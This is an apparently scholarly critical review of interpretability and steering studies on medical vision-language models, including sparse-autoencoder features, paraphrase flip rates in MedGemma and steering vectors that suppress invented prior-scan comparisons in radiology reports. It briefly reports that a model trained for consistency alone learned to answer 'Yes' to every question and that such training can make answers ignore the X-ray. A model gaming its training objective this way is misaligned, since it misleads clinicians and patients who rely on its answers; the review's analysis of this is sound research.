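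The evidence from Abdulaal and colleagues doesn't establish that their method is "verifiably faithful" to the image encoder, as they describe it. If the images that activate a feature usually show both a pacemaker and an enlarged heart, the feature's description could name either. A language model then writes the report. Giving that model the reason for the scan and the patient's earlier reports raised the recall part of the RadFact score from 28.2 to 39.8, so some of the content of the generated reports did not come from image features.

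Their image-editing experiment is more convincing. They raised or lowered a feature's activation, decoded the result, and used an image generator to draw the corresponding X-ray. Changing the pacemaker feature made a pacemaker appear or disappear, and changing the cardiomegaly feature altered the size of the heart. The experiment tests what a feature represents without relying on its label, but the paper shows examples for only these two features.

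CXR-LanIC uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but take in one set of a model's internal values and predict another. Tang and colleagues trained 100 of them and selected about 5,000 patterns. A logistic regression then predicts each finding from a weighted sum of 20 to 50 patterns, so a user can see how much each pattern contributed.

However, the transcoders received the image along with the radiologist's report, including the "Impression" section from which software had extracted the diagnostic labels. A pattern that seems to detect an effusion in the image could therefore be detecting the word "effusion", and a new X-ray wouldn't come with a finished report. Tang and colleagues give an average accuracy of 0.88 for the original classifier but no figure for the interpretable replacement. They had not yet labelled the patterns or asked radiologists to assess them.

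Wesp and colleagues trained SAEs on 909,873 image slices and used the features to classify anatomy. With only ten features, BiomedParse retained 87.8% of the AUC obtained from its full vectors (about 0.80, down from 0.907), and DINOv3 retained 82.4%. These percentages overstate how much performance was kept, because random guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, would retain 55% of BiomedParse's full AUC. Measured above chance, ten features kept about 73% of BiomedParse's performance and 61% of DINOv3's.

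As a control, the study used a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. SAEs reconstructed its hidden states with an $R^2$ of up to 0.915, close to the 0.941 for the trained model, but its features reached an AUC of only 0.606–0.651. An SAE can therefore reconstruct hidden states accurately even when they contain little useful information.

The researchers checked the labels by having a second run of MedGemma 27B choose each feature's description from five options. It was right for 70 of 100 BiomedParse features and 83 of 100 DINOv3 features, against 20 expected by chance. But the researchers had picked the 100 features from each model with the most consistent images. The second run also saw the same images that the first had used to write the descriptions, so the test doesn't show that a feature responds to new images that fit its label. The dataset contained no pathological cases, so the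 features cover anatomy, scan type and patient characteristics, and the study provides no evidence about disease.

Even a fully interpretable image encoder would not explain a medical VLM's answer, because the language model may not use what the encoder represents. In addition, SAE-Rad decomposes only a single summary vector for the X-ray, while MAIRA-2's language model receives 1,369 image tokens. To connect an encoder feature to an answer, a researcher would have to change the feature, run the rest of the model and measure the answer margin.

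### Do the same features stay active when little has changed?

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether the features for an object stay active when a detail is added. They recorded which features were active at a noun such as "shovel", then added one to five compatible adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". Typically, 20–60% of the original features switched off, and more adjectives switched off more of them.

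In a medical prompt, the equivalent would be changing "effusion" to "small effusion". If 40 of 100 active features then switched off, an auditor comparing the lists of active features before and after could wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented the effusion. The same problem affects claims about features that differ between two wordings of a question, such as Feature 3818 in MedGemma. A difference is informative only if it is larger than the usual turnover in active features.

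Some of the loss may be harmless, because about 60% of the lost features in the middle layers had been active earlier in the computation and the model may already have used them. At the noun, about 80% of these features ended up close to zero rather than strongly negative, which suggests that the signal faded and was not opposed. Bolik and colleagues also found that SAEs could keep the original features active in artificial data with known concepts, so the instability isn't inherent to the method. But none of their explanations accounts for all of the losses. Their experiments used only text, and they did not test BatchTopK SAEs like the one trained on MAIRA-2.

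### Do features miss cases that their labels cover?

A feature may be active only on pleural effusions and still miss many of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such misses in Gemma 2 2B, a text-only model. They had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a feature, then counted how many also activated it. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer.

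Blinded raters judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. Poor imitation alone therefore does not explain the failures.

One cause is feature absorption. A feature for mathematics may stay off when a more specific feature for algebra is active, because using one feature instead of two lowers the SAE's sparsity penalty. Similarly, in a radiology model, a general effusion feature could stay off when a feature for effusions after surgery is active.

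MAIRA-2 may have this problem. Its feature for an elevated hemidiaphragm had an $F_1$ score of 0.97, one of the best in the study, but was active on only 159 of 500,000 sampled tokens. Another feature with almost the same label was active on 14,739. The two may respond at different places in a report, but the first may also miss most of the cases its label covers. Its $F_1$ score would barely reflect such misses, because the inactive examples were chosen at random and would rarely include an elevated hemidiaphragm.

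About 94% of the highly interpretable SAE features in Gemma responded to more than half of the new texts, and researchers can run this test before they rely on a feature. However, Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled, partly because rare features, which are often the clinically interesting ones, had too few examples. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, so a larger SAE may have more specific features that are individually less reliable. An inactive effusion feature is poor evidence that there is no effusion, although an active one can be a reason to look for it.

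### Are readable features useful for steering?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau-b) of 0.298 between how interpretable an SAE's features were and how well they steered the text. If there were no ties, the more interpretable SAE would also be better at steering in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, compared with 50% by chance.

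They then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words. This improved steering scores by 52.5% on average over the best earlier selection method. Among these stronger features, interpretability and steering performance were no longer correlated. This may partly explain the MAIRA-2 results, since Bouzid and colleagues chose features mainly by their label scores. A label score measures how well a description predicts when a feature is active, while steering depends on how the feature's direction affects later layers.

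Researchers also disagree about whether SAEs are worth using for steering at all. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, rates steered text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria (including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent) and takes the harmonic mean. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, while a zero on any criterion gives zero overall. Wu and colleagues concluded that simple baselines beat SAEs, and that asking for the concept in the prompt worked far better than changing hidden states.

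Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had relied on poor labels. They matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept only features with a measurable effect on the output, and tuned the steering strength for each one. In Gemma 2 9B, SAE steering then came close to LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. It still did worse than prompting, so the subtitle's claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" holds only for some baselines.

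Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so their results show that some features steer well, but not that an SAE can steer towards any concept a user chooses. They also needed labelled examples, whereas part of the original appeal of SAEs was that they require none. A hospital that wanted reports to omit comparisons with earlier scans should first try prompting for that or fine-tuning the model.

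SAEs may still be useful for finding faults in a model even if they steer it poorly. Metzger and colleagues describe them as tools for auditing a trained model and forming hypotheses about its failures, but say features can't establish that a recommendation is correct or safe. For example, if a chest-tube feature is active on most films where a model wrongly reports a pneumothorax, a developer can edit the tube out of those films and see whether the answers change. That test would work even if the feature's label was imprecise or the feature missed some tubes.

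## Why does rewording a question change the answer, and can the cause be removed?

MedGemma 4B answered "Yes" to "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" but "No" to "Is there radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung?" for the same film. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) measured how often medical VLMs contradict themselves when a question is reworded. They then used a sparse autoencoder to look for a cause inside MedGemma 4B and tried to remove it. In a follow-up, they fine-tuned the model instead.

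### Counting flips

The PSF-Med benchmark has 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States (MIMIC-CXR), Spain (PadChest) and Vietnam (VinDr-CXR), with 92,856 rewordings written by GPT-4. About four fifths of the questions ask whether a finding is present. The researchers discarded rewordings that a clinical language model rated as too different from the original, that reversed the meaning ("Is X absent?"), or that failed a check by another language model.

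The flip rate is the share of yes-or-no questions for which at least one rewording changes the model's answer. It ranged from 3% to 37% across nine models. The share of rewordings that change the answer is much lower. In the first version of the benchmark, MedGemma 4B flipped on 15.6% of the MIMIC-CXR questions but only 4.8% of the rewordings.

A per-question flip rate also depends on how many rewordings each question has. MedGemma 4B flipped on 12.4% of questions with three rewordings and 18.2% of those with five. The first version of PSF-Med had 4.7 rewordings per question and flip rates of 8% to 58%, while the revised version has about 3.5 rewordings and flip rates of 3% to 37%. Some of the drop may come from giving the models fewer chances to flip, though the revision also changed the checks, the datasets and the list of models.

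Changing how a question frames presence or absence, such as asking "Can X be identified?" instead of "Is there X?", flipped the answer 39.4% of the time. The other four types of rewording, including synonyms and changes in word order, flipped it 7.2–10.4% of the time.

Some of these flips may be correct. Some rewordings add words like "significant", and an effusion can be present without being significant. The researchers also treat "lung collapse" as a synonym for atelectasis, but elsewhere they treat "collapsed lung" as a synonym for pneumothorax. A model that took both phrases to mean pneumothorax could reasonably change its answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that formal human review would strengthen the benchmark.

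### Can a model be consistent because it ignores the image?

A model that answers from the name of the finding alone will rarely change its answer when a question is reworded, because the finding stays the same. To test for this, Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced each X-ray with a blank image, and separately with a random X-ray from another patient. The table gives their results in percent for MIMIC-CXR questions about whether a finding is present.

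| Model | Flip rate, real image | Flip rate, blank image | Same answer with blank image | Different answer with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4 | 15.2 | 85.0 | 19.6 |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2 | 44.3 | 66.4 | 30.8 |
| CheXagent | 28.1 | 29.3 | 71.2 | 26.4 |

MedGemma-27B changed its answer when a question was reworded (a "flip") about half as often as MedGemma-4B, but 85.0% of its answers stayed the same without a usable image. Choosing between them by flip rate would favor the model whose answers depend less on the X-ray. The researchers conclude that low flip rates may come partly from language priors, and that consistency and use of the image may be in tension.

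The first conclusion is sound as a warning, but 85.0% is not the share of answers that ignore the image. A model's default answer to an unusable image can match its answer to the real film, as in Lotfinia and colleagues' tests, and a random replacement X-ray will often have the same correct answer as the original. MedGemma-27B was also slightly more accurate than MedGemma-4B on questions with verified labels (74.8% against 71.2%).

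The evidence for a tension between using the image and answering consistently is weaker. CheXagent flipped the most of the three models, yet its answers depended on the image less than MedGemma-4B's did. Both MedGemma models flipped more often when the image was blank, so the real X-ray made their answers more stable. In a separate check of 200 PadChest questions, the model's attention covered 14.2% of the radiologists' boxes when its answers were consistent and 8.4% when they flipped. If anything, this suggests better use of the image goes with fewer flips. These comparisons come from the first version of the benchmark, so the ranking of the two MedGemma models should be checked again on the revised rewordings.

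### How Feature 3818 was found

For the internal analysis, the researchers built FlipBank, a set of 158 cases in which MedGemma 4B clearly changed its answer between two very similar questions. The set covers 142 X-rays and 23 findings, with 94 changes from "Yes" to "No" and 64 from "No" to "Yes".

In each case, they took the hidden state at the last token in layer 17 for both wordings and passed it through an SAE with 16,384 features, of which about 77 are active per token. They subtracted each feature's activation for the original question from its activation for the rewording. Feature 3818 was consistently among the features that changed most, and the size of its change correlated with the shift in the answer margin (r = 0.71).

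Sadanandan and Behzadan first interpreted the feature as a response to formal wording that makes the model more reluctant to say "Yes". They changed this interpretation in the follow-up, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. There they argue that it separates questions about the presence of a finding from questions about ruling it out. The activations they report fit neither account well:

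| Question | Activation of Feature 3818 |
|---|---|
| "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" | 342 |
| "Any evidence of X here?" | 68 |
| "Is cardiomegaly present?" | 312 |
| "Big heart?" | 23 |
| "Does this show X?" | 0–50 in the first paper, 296 in the follow-up |
| "Can you exclude pneumothorax?" | 0 |
| "Is there evidence of mass?" | 0 |
| "Can you see a tumor?" | 140 |

The first four rows support the formal-wording account. But "Can you exclude pneumothorax?" is formal and doesn't activate the feature, and the casual question about a tumour activates it more than the formal question about a mass. The second account doesn't explain the result for the mass question, which asks about presence but also leaves the feature at zero. The follow-up's main test used 16 prompts about one X-ray, too few to settle what the feature represents.

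The direction of the flips is also a problem for the first account. If formal wording activates the feature and pushes the answer towards "No", formal rewordings should mostly turn "Yes" into "No". But in one published example, the answer changes from "No" to "Yes" when "Does this show atelectasis?" is reworded as "Is there evidence of lung collapse?"

### Patching one flip

To test whether the feature affects the answer, the researchers ran the reworded question again and removed only the change in Feature 3818:

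$$x_{\text{patched}} = x_{\text{reworded}} - (f_{\text{reworded}} - f_{\text{original}})\,d$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state at layer 17, $f$ is the activation of Feature 3818, and $d$ is its direction in the SAE's dictionary. The rest of the hidden state keeps its value from the reworded question.

In one case, the original question was "Is there pleural effusion?" and the rewording was "Is pleural fluid present?" The margin is the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No".

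| | Feature 3818 | Margin | Normalised P(Yes) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | +8.75 | 0.9998 | Yes |
| Rewording | 268 | −0.625 | 0.35 | No |
| Rewording, patched | 0 | +2.0 | 0.88 | Yes |

The rewording lowered the margin by 9.375. Subtracting 268 times the feature's direction raised it by 2.625, which recovered 28% of the loss and restored "Yes". The other 72% must come from elsewhere in the model. Recovering 7% of the loss would have been enough to restore "Yes" because the reworded margin was close to zero.

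Patching ten randomly selected features recovered 8% on average. This is a weak comparison because the researchers picked features that had barely changed between the two questions. By the formula above, patching such a feature subtracts almost nothing, so it should recover very little. They could have subtracted random directions of the same length as the Feature 3818 patch to test whether any disturbance of that size raises the margin.

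### All 158 cases

Across FlipBank, Sadanandan and Behzadan report that the patch recovered 44.8% of the margin on average (95% interval 40.1–49.5%). It fully reversed the flip in 23 cases (15%). Recovery was similar for every type of finding (39.7–48.2%), as expected if the feature responds to the question rather than the disease. Recovery was below 25% in 43 cases, in which the feature had usually changed less.

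Recovery exceeded 50% in 62 cases, so in at least 39 of them the patch undid more than half of the shift without restoring the original answer. This can happen only if the margin was further from zero after the rewording than before, which means the model was more confident in its new answer. In those cases, the original answer may have been a chance result. Recovery measures movement back toward the original answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

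The researchers also applied the patch to 158 cases without a flip, and the margin moved by only 0.03 on average. They take this as evidence that the patch targets the cause of flips. But the follow-up found that Feature 3818 changed in only three of 30 pairs without a flip, so the patch usually had nothing to subtract.

FlipBank contains only cases where the answer flipped, so the 44.8% doesn't measure how much of MedGemma's sensitivity to wording the feature causes. The search also covered only one layer of one model. The researchers list the feature's activation at seven layers and describe a peak at layer 17, but McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained separate SAEs for each layer in *Gemma Scope 2*. Feature 3818 in the layer 10 dictionary may therefore be unrelated to Feature 3818 in the layer 17 dictionary.

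### Suppressing the feature or rewriting the question

The patch can't be applied in ordinary use because there is no "original" question to compare with. The researchers instead set Feature 3818 to zero for every question by subtracting its whole contribution, $f\,d$. They compared this with a much simpler remedy, rewriting each question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" before the model receives it. The table gives the results for MIMIC-CXR in percent.

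| Method | Flip rate | Accuracy | Same answer with blank image | Different answer with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.6 | 78.2 | 66.4 | 30.8 |
| Feature 3818 suppressed | 10.8 | 76.9 | 63.1 | 32.4 |
| Fixed template | 12.4 | 77.6 | 65.9 | 30.2 |
| Both | 9.2 | 76.1 | 62.4 | 33.1 |

On the 4,407 questions, suppressing the feature prevents about 210 flips and loses about 57 correct answers. The template prevents about 140 flips and loses about 26 correct answers, so it loses fewer for each flip prevented. On PadChest, suppression lowered the flip rate from 42.4% to 33.8%, and the template lowered it to 35.2%.

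The template should have prevented many more flips. The models choose the most likely token at each step, so the same X-ray and the same sentence always produce the same answer. Every remaining flip must therefore have come from a question for which the template did not turn all versions into the same sentence. The template relied on a dictionary of 14 findings and their synonyms, which left 12% of questions unchanged. A better dictionary could bring flips close to zero on simple questions about whether a finding is present, without changing the model.

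Using a single template would make the answers consistent but not necessarily correct. Some wordings make a model more likely to answer "Yes" than others, so a hospital would have to choose its template by accuracy on labelled films. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* notes that changes to prompts sometimes significantly affected benchmark scores. The layout of the answer options can also affect scores. On 507 questions in *CXR-ContraBench* (2026), a test of how models handle negated findings, MedGemma scored 24.1% in the original layout and 46.9% when the options were shuffled.

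The control for suppression is better than the one for patching. Suppressing another feature that was about as active left the flip rate at 15.4%, so altering just any strong feature isn't enough to reduce flips. But Feature 3818 is not unique, since Sadanandan and Behzadan report that suppressing any one of the five features that changed most in FlipBank reduced flips by 18–31%. The effect seems more likely to be shared by several features than to come from one.

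The researchers present the last two columns as evidence that suppression makes the model rely more on the image. The changes are in the right direction but are only 3.3 and 1.6 points. If the feature pushes answers towards "No", suppressing it may just have moved more margins close to zero, where any change of image can flip the answer. The researchers did not measure how false positives and false negatives changed, which would help tell these explanations apart. Swapping in X-rays with known labels, as Lotfinia and colleagues did, would test more directly whether the answers depend on the disease being present.

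### Does the dictionary fit MedGemma?

*PSF-Med* wrongly describes MedGemma 4B as a derivative of Gemma 2 and the SAEs as trained on Gemma 2. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* says that MedGemma is based on Gemma 3, and McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs on Gemma 3. The "2" in "Gemma Scope 2" is the release number. The model card for the exact set of SAEs that *PSF-Med* lists, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, confirms that they were trained on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B. The experiment therefore used SAEs from the right model family, and the mistake is in the description. The paper also says that it took its attention maps from "cross-attention layers", which Gemma 3 doesn't have.

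Google trained the SAEs on Gemma 3 before any medical training, so they might not work as well on MedGemma. In the follow-up, Sadanandan and Behzadan tested this by measuring how well the SAE reconstructed MedGemma's hidden states on 100 medical and 100 general prompts. It explained about 99.7% of the variance for both sets.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that the features have kept their meaning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared the internal states of Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning on several tasks. The hidden states barely changed direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 (1 means the same direction). The SAE features derived from them changed far more, with similarities as low as 0.557 in a late layer. In the middle layer, the closest match to layer 17 in MedGemma 4B, the feature similarities were between 0.83 and 0.96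 at the end of training. MedGemma's medical training was far more extensive than this fine-tuning, so its features may have changed more.

This makes the label less certain, but it does not undermine the finding that subtracting the direction changes MedGemma's answers, which the researchers measured in MedGemma itself. Google also recommends dictionaries with about 64,000 or 256,000 features for most uses, and one that large might split Feature 3818 into several features with clearer meanings.

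### Fine-tuning selected layers

Because Feature 3818 is in layer 17, Sadanandan and Behzadan next trained LoRA weights, a small set of additional weights, in layers 15 to 19. Sadanandan and Behzadan published this study at a conference on machine learning for health in June 2026. The training set had 500 pairs of questions, and the loss for each pair was

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D(p\,\|\,p') + D(p'\,\|\,p)\big] - \log p(y) - \log p'(y)$$

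where $p$ and $p'$ are the model's yes/no probabilities for the original and the rewording, and $y$ is the correct answer. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The first part rewards consistency and the rest rewards correct answers.

The second part is essential because, when trained for consistency alone, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question. It was perfectly consistent but about 50% accurate.

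The full loss gave these results:

| | MIMIC-CXR, before | After | PadChest, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate (%) | 14.6 | 4.4 | 13.6 | 7.8 |
| Mean difference in margin | 1.63 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy (%) | 84.2 | 82.3 | 66.4 | 69.4 |

On MIMIC-CXR, the number of questions with a flip fell from 23 to 7 out of 158. (FlipBank's 23 reversals also came from 158 cases, but the researchers say the two sets don't overlap.) The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and the model lost only three correct answers. Results on PadChest also improved, although the training used none of its films.

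The difference in margin is harder to interpret because it would also shrink if training made all the margins smaller, even if the model were no more consistent relative to its confidence. The researchers don't report the typical margin size after training, so the flip rate is the safer measure.

They then trained other layers to see whether the choice of layers 15 to 19 had helped. On 355 validation questions, the mean difference in margin was:

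| Layers trained | Mean difference in margin |
|---|---|
| None | 1.87 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.26 |
| 5 to 9, chosen at random | 0.30 |
| All 34 | 0.34 |
| 15 to 19 | 0.38 |
| 25 to 33 | 0.70 |

Fine-tuning five randomly chosen layers worked slightly better than fine-tuning the five chosen because of Feature 3818. The internal analysis therefore didn't help to choose the layers, although the paper's title suggests it did. Sadanandan and Behzadan say that the best place to intervene may not be where a mechanism appears, and suggest that early layers can stop the sensitivity to rewording from developing. The success of the fine-tuning also isn't evidence that Feature 3818 caused the sensitivity, because they used a general-purpose training method that worked nearly everywhere they applied it.

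### Why do the baseline flip rates differ?

In a third paper, *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested the same model again and reported much higher flip rates. The table shows their figures for MedGemma 4B before any intervention.

| Questions | Counted per | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, first version of PSF-Med | Question | 15.6 |
| The same | Rewording | 4.8 |
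| MIMIC-CXR, presence questions only | Question | 18.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR, 158 questions, half "Yes" | Question | 14.6 |
| MIMIC-CXR, 98 questions, about half "Yes" | Question | 42.9 |
| PadChest, first version of PSF-Med | Question | 42.4 |
| PadChest, 250 questions, half "Yes" | Unclear | 13.6 |
| PadChest, 861 questions, 81% "Yes" | Question | 81.7 |

Some of the differences in flip rate have simple explanations. Presence questions flip more than the full set, and a rate counted per rewording can't be higher than one counted per question when each question has the same number of rewordings. The researchers call the 861 PadChest questions a "flip bank", which suggests that they chose questions likely to flip. For the 250 PadChest questions, the 7.8% flip rate after training can't have been counted per question, because 7.8% of 250 is 19.5, which isn't a whole number.

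The gap between 14.6% and 42.9% is harder to explain. Both sets contain balanced yes-or-no questions from MIMIC-CXR, and both papers read the answer from the scores for "Yes" and "No". The second set has five rewordings per question, but that explains little of the gap, because PSF-Med questions with five rewordings flipped only 18.2% of the time. For another model, LLaVA-Rad, the PadChest flip rate is 58.2% in the first version of *PSF-Med* and 1.5% in *Consistent but Dangerous*. Before-and-after comparisons on one set are usable, but a flip rate from one paper can't serve as the baseline for another until someone publishes the individual questions and answers.

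### Did the fine-tuned model stop using the image?

The conference paper did not test whether its fine-tuned model still used the X-ray. *Consistent but Dangerous* tested this on a version of MedGemma 4B with LoRA weights in the same layers, 15 to 19. That version may not be the same model, because *Consistent but Dangerous* describes training for consistency but doesn't mention the reward for correct answers.

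On the 98 MIMIC-CXR questions, the flip rate fell from 42.9% to 20.4%, but the share of questions whose answers were consistent and also stayed the same without the image rose from 25.5% to 58.2%. The researchers call such answers "Dangerous" and conclude that training for consistency makes models rely on the text.

Much of that rise comes from how "Dangerous" is defined. An answer has to be consistent to count, so the share can grow when an answer that never depended on the image stops flipping. Counting all answers that stayed the same without the image, consistent or not, gives 54 of the 98 before training and 64 after, which is still worse, but by much less. The same problem affects the strong negative correlation (r = −0.89) that the researchers report between flip rate and the "Dangerous" share.

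PadChest provides better evidence for their conclusion. There, the share of all answers that stayed the same without the image rose from 42.9% to 71.8%. Accuracy also rose, from 42.3% to 71.7%, but 81% of the correct answers in that set are "Yes", so a model that had started answering "Yes" more often would show the same improvement.

Sadanandan and Behzadan propose rewarding consistency only when the answer differs from the one the model gives without an image. This would have a similar flaw to CORAL's reward. If the model answers "No" without an image, it would get no reward for correctly and consistently answering "No" about a healthy lung. It would be safer to train the model on pairs of X-rays with known labels for the same finding, and reward it for keeping its answer when the wording changes and for changing its answer when the label differs.

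## Can changing internal states stop invented findings in radiology reports?

A report makes many claims, and each can be wrong in several ways, so it has no single answer margin as a yes-or-no question does. *GREEN* (2024), which introduced a widely used score for reports, sorts errors into six types: false findings, missing findings, wrong locations, wrong severities, false comparisons with an earlier scan, and missing comparisons. An intervention that reduces one type may increase another. A change early in a report can also alter everything after it.

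A model that receives a single X-ray may write "no interval change" or "worsening opacity", although it has no earlier film to compare. Yes-or-no questions rarely cause this error, which could delay treatment if the model wrongly calls a finding stable. In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace these invented comparisons to the training text, citing an earlier analysis that found references to previous examinations in over 76% of MIMIC-CXR reports.

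The prompt can make the problem worse. In *CCD*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025) gave LLaVA-Med one frontal X-ray and added the "comparison" section of the patient's original report to the prompt. The model's score for reporting pleural effusions fell from 54.2 to 41.8.

### How do researchers score a report?

General text scores such as BLEU count shared words and phrases. *RadOT-Eval* (2026) notes that these scores were not designed with omissions, invented findings or comparison errors in mind. Studies of radiology reports therefore add clinical scores, which compare the generated report with the radiologist's.

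| Score | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| CheXbert F1 | Labels for 14 observations, such as oedema | Location, severity and anything outside the list |
| RadGraph F1 | Clinical terms and the relations between them | How much an error matters to the patient |
| GREEN | Findings and errors identified by a language model | Errors that the language model misjudges |

GREEN divides the number of matched findings by the total of matched findings and clinically significant errors:

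$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

GREEN agrees only partly with radiologists. *RadMatch* (2026) reports that, on one set of reports, GREEN's rank correlation (tau-b) with radiologists' error counts was 0.63, while experts agreed with each other at 0.81. *RadAgent* (2026) describes a length problem on CT reports, where the GREEN score can fall sharply if the radiologist listed many normal structures and the model focused on the abnormal ones.

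All three scores treat the radiologist's report as the truth, so they penalise a model for reporting a real finding that the radiologist left out. GREEN can also penalise a model for not making a comparison with an earlier film that it wasn't given. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) notes more broadly that neither CheXbert nor RadGraph determines whether the available evidence supports every statement.

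Counting only false findings is worse, because a model can lower that count by writing less. Suppose an X-ray shows five findings. The original report mentions four of them and invents two. An intervention then halves the report, removing true and false findings alike:

| | Original report | Shortened report |
|---|---|---|
| True findings reported | 4 | 2 |
| False findings | 2 | 1 |
| Missing findings | 1 | 3 |
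| Share of reported findings that are false | 33% | 33% |
| GREEN | 4/7 = 0.57 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

The number of false findings has halved, but the model does not distinguish true findings from false ones any better. A lower count alone doesn't show that it does, because even a blank report would have no false findings.

### How does steering work?

The MAIRA-2 experiment steered reports by adding the direction of an SAE feature to the hidden states. The direction can also come from other sources, so the general form is

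$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $v$ is a direction that represents some property of the text, and $\lambda$ is the strength, which is negative when the aim is to push the model away from the property. Subtracting Feature 3818 in MedGemma was also a form of steering, whereas CRAFT nearly switched off whole attention heads.

One way to find $v$ is to run the model on the same X-ray with two texts, such as "unchanged small effusion" and "small effusion", and subtract one hidden state from the other. Averaging over many pairs should cancel what is specific to each patient. But if the reports with comparisons tend to describe sicker patients in more detail, the average will contain some of that clinical content.

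Researchers then choose which layers and tokens to add the vector to, whether to add it to the attention output or the whole layer's output, and how strongly to add it. If the strength is too low, the vector has no effect, and if it is too high, the model produces incoherent text. Researchers should choose the strength on separate validation data, as they should the layer for a probe.

Li and colleagues use a version that keeps the hidden state's length constant. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4), where the first number represents comparison style and the second represents everything else. With $v$ = (1, 0) and $\lambda$ = −0.3, the method divides the state by its length of 5, subtracts 0.3 from the first number, and rescales the result to length 5. This gives about (1.76, 4.68), which reduces the comparison style but also amplifies everything else because of the rescaling.

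### Steering away from invented comparisons

Li and colleagues built their direction from MIMIC-CXR reports and versions of the same reports with the comparisons removed. They found 84,631 pairs that differed and used 5,000 for the vectors. They wanted a direction that contained the style of comparison without any clinical content, and constructed it in four steps:

1. A language model splits each report into findings and sorts them into classes such as "improved", "worsened" and "unchanged".
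2. For each pair of texts, the method subtracts the hidden states at the final token.
3. In each class, it finds the direction along which these differences vary most.
4. A procedure called QR factorisation makes the class directions perpendicular to one another, and the method averages them.

The researchers argue that the clinical content differs between classes and cancels out, leaving the shared style. They describe the result as perpendicular to the clinical content, but the factorisation doesn't ensure this because it makes the class directions perpendicular to each other and uses no separate direction for clinical findings.

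The QR step can even make it harder to isolate comparison style, because it removes from each later direction whatever it shares with the earlier ones, and the shared part is the style. Suppose the "improved" direction is an equal mix of style and improvement, and the "worsened" direction is an equal mix of style and worsening. A plain average of the two has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with pure style, compared with 0.79 after the QR step. If the method does isolate comparison style, that is probably because of the sorting into classes.

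The researchers tested three models on the "Impression" section, the short summary at the end of a report, using 1,000 test cases from each dataset. The table gives results for BiomedGPT, the only model on which the method worked. FilBERT is a classifier that detects references to earlier scans, and macro-F1 is the average F1 score over the 14 CheXpert labels.

| Dataset and steering | FilBERT score (lower is better) | Comparison words (% of tokens) | Macro-F1 |
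|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, none | 0.237 | 0.81 | 0.224 |
| MIMIC-CXR, attention outputs | 0.189 | 0.79 | 0.321 |
| CheXpert Plus, none | 0.223 | 15.8 | 0.303 |
| CheXpert Plus, attention outputs | 0.153 | 17.2 | 0.323 |
| IU-Xray, none | 0.198 | 16.6 | 0.412 |
| IU-Xray, all layers | 0.124 | 12.0 | 0.416 |

On IU-Xray, both measures of comparison improved and clinical accuracy held steady. On MIMIC-CXR, the share of comparison words barely changed. On CheXpert Plus it rose, so the method fails there by the researchers' own rule, which requires a reduction. The FilBERT score is also hard to interpret. One passage defines it as the probability that a report contains no history, which would make a lower score worse. Some example reports score 2 or 3, which can't be probabilities.

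The large gain in macro-F1 on MIMIC-CXR may not come from steering. With another variant, which adds the vector to the input as an extra token, macro-F1 rose from 0.224 to 0.295 even though both comparison measures stayed the same to four decimal places. Reports that hardly changed should not improve that much, so about three quarters of the large gain could reflect a difference in how the researchers scored the reports.

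Random and shuffled vectors did not reduce comparisons, which is good evidence that the direction matters. But the best strength varied from −0.1 to −0.5 between datasets, and the researchers appear to have chosen it using the same cases on which they report results. The direction from MIMIC-CXR transferred to other datasets, but a hospital could not rely on the same strength working on its own data.

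The method raised the FilBERT score on a smaller model with a two-layer decoder but had no effect on LLaVA-Med. Li and colleagues suggest that steering doesn't work on LLaVA-Med because it, like MedGemma, receives image tokens as part of the input, while BiomedGPT accesses the image through separate attention steps. However, LLaVA-Med's original reports contained almost no comparison words, so the method had little to remove.

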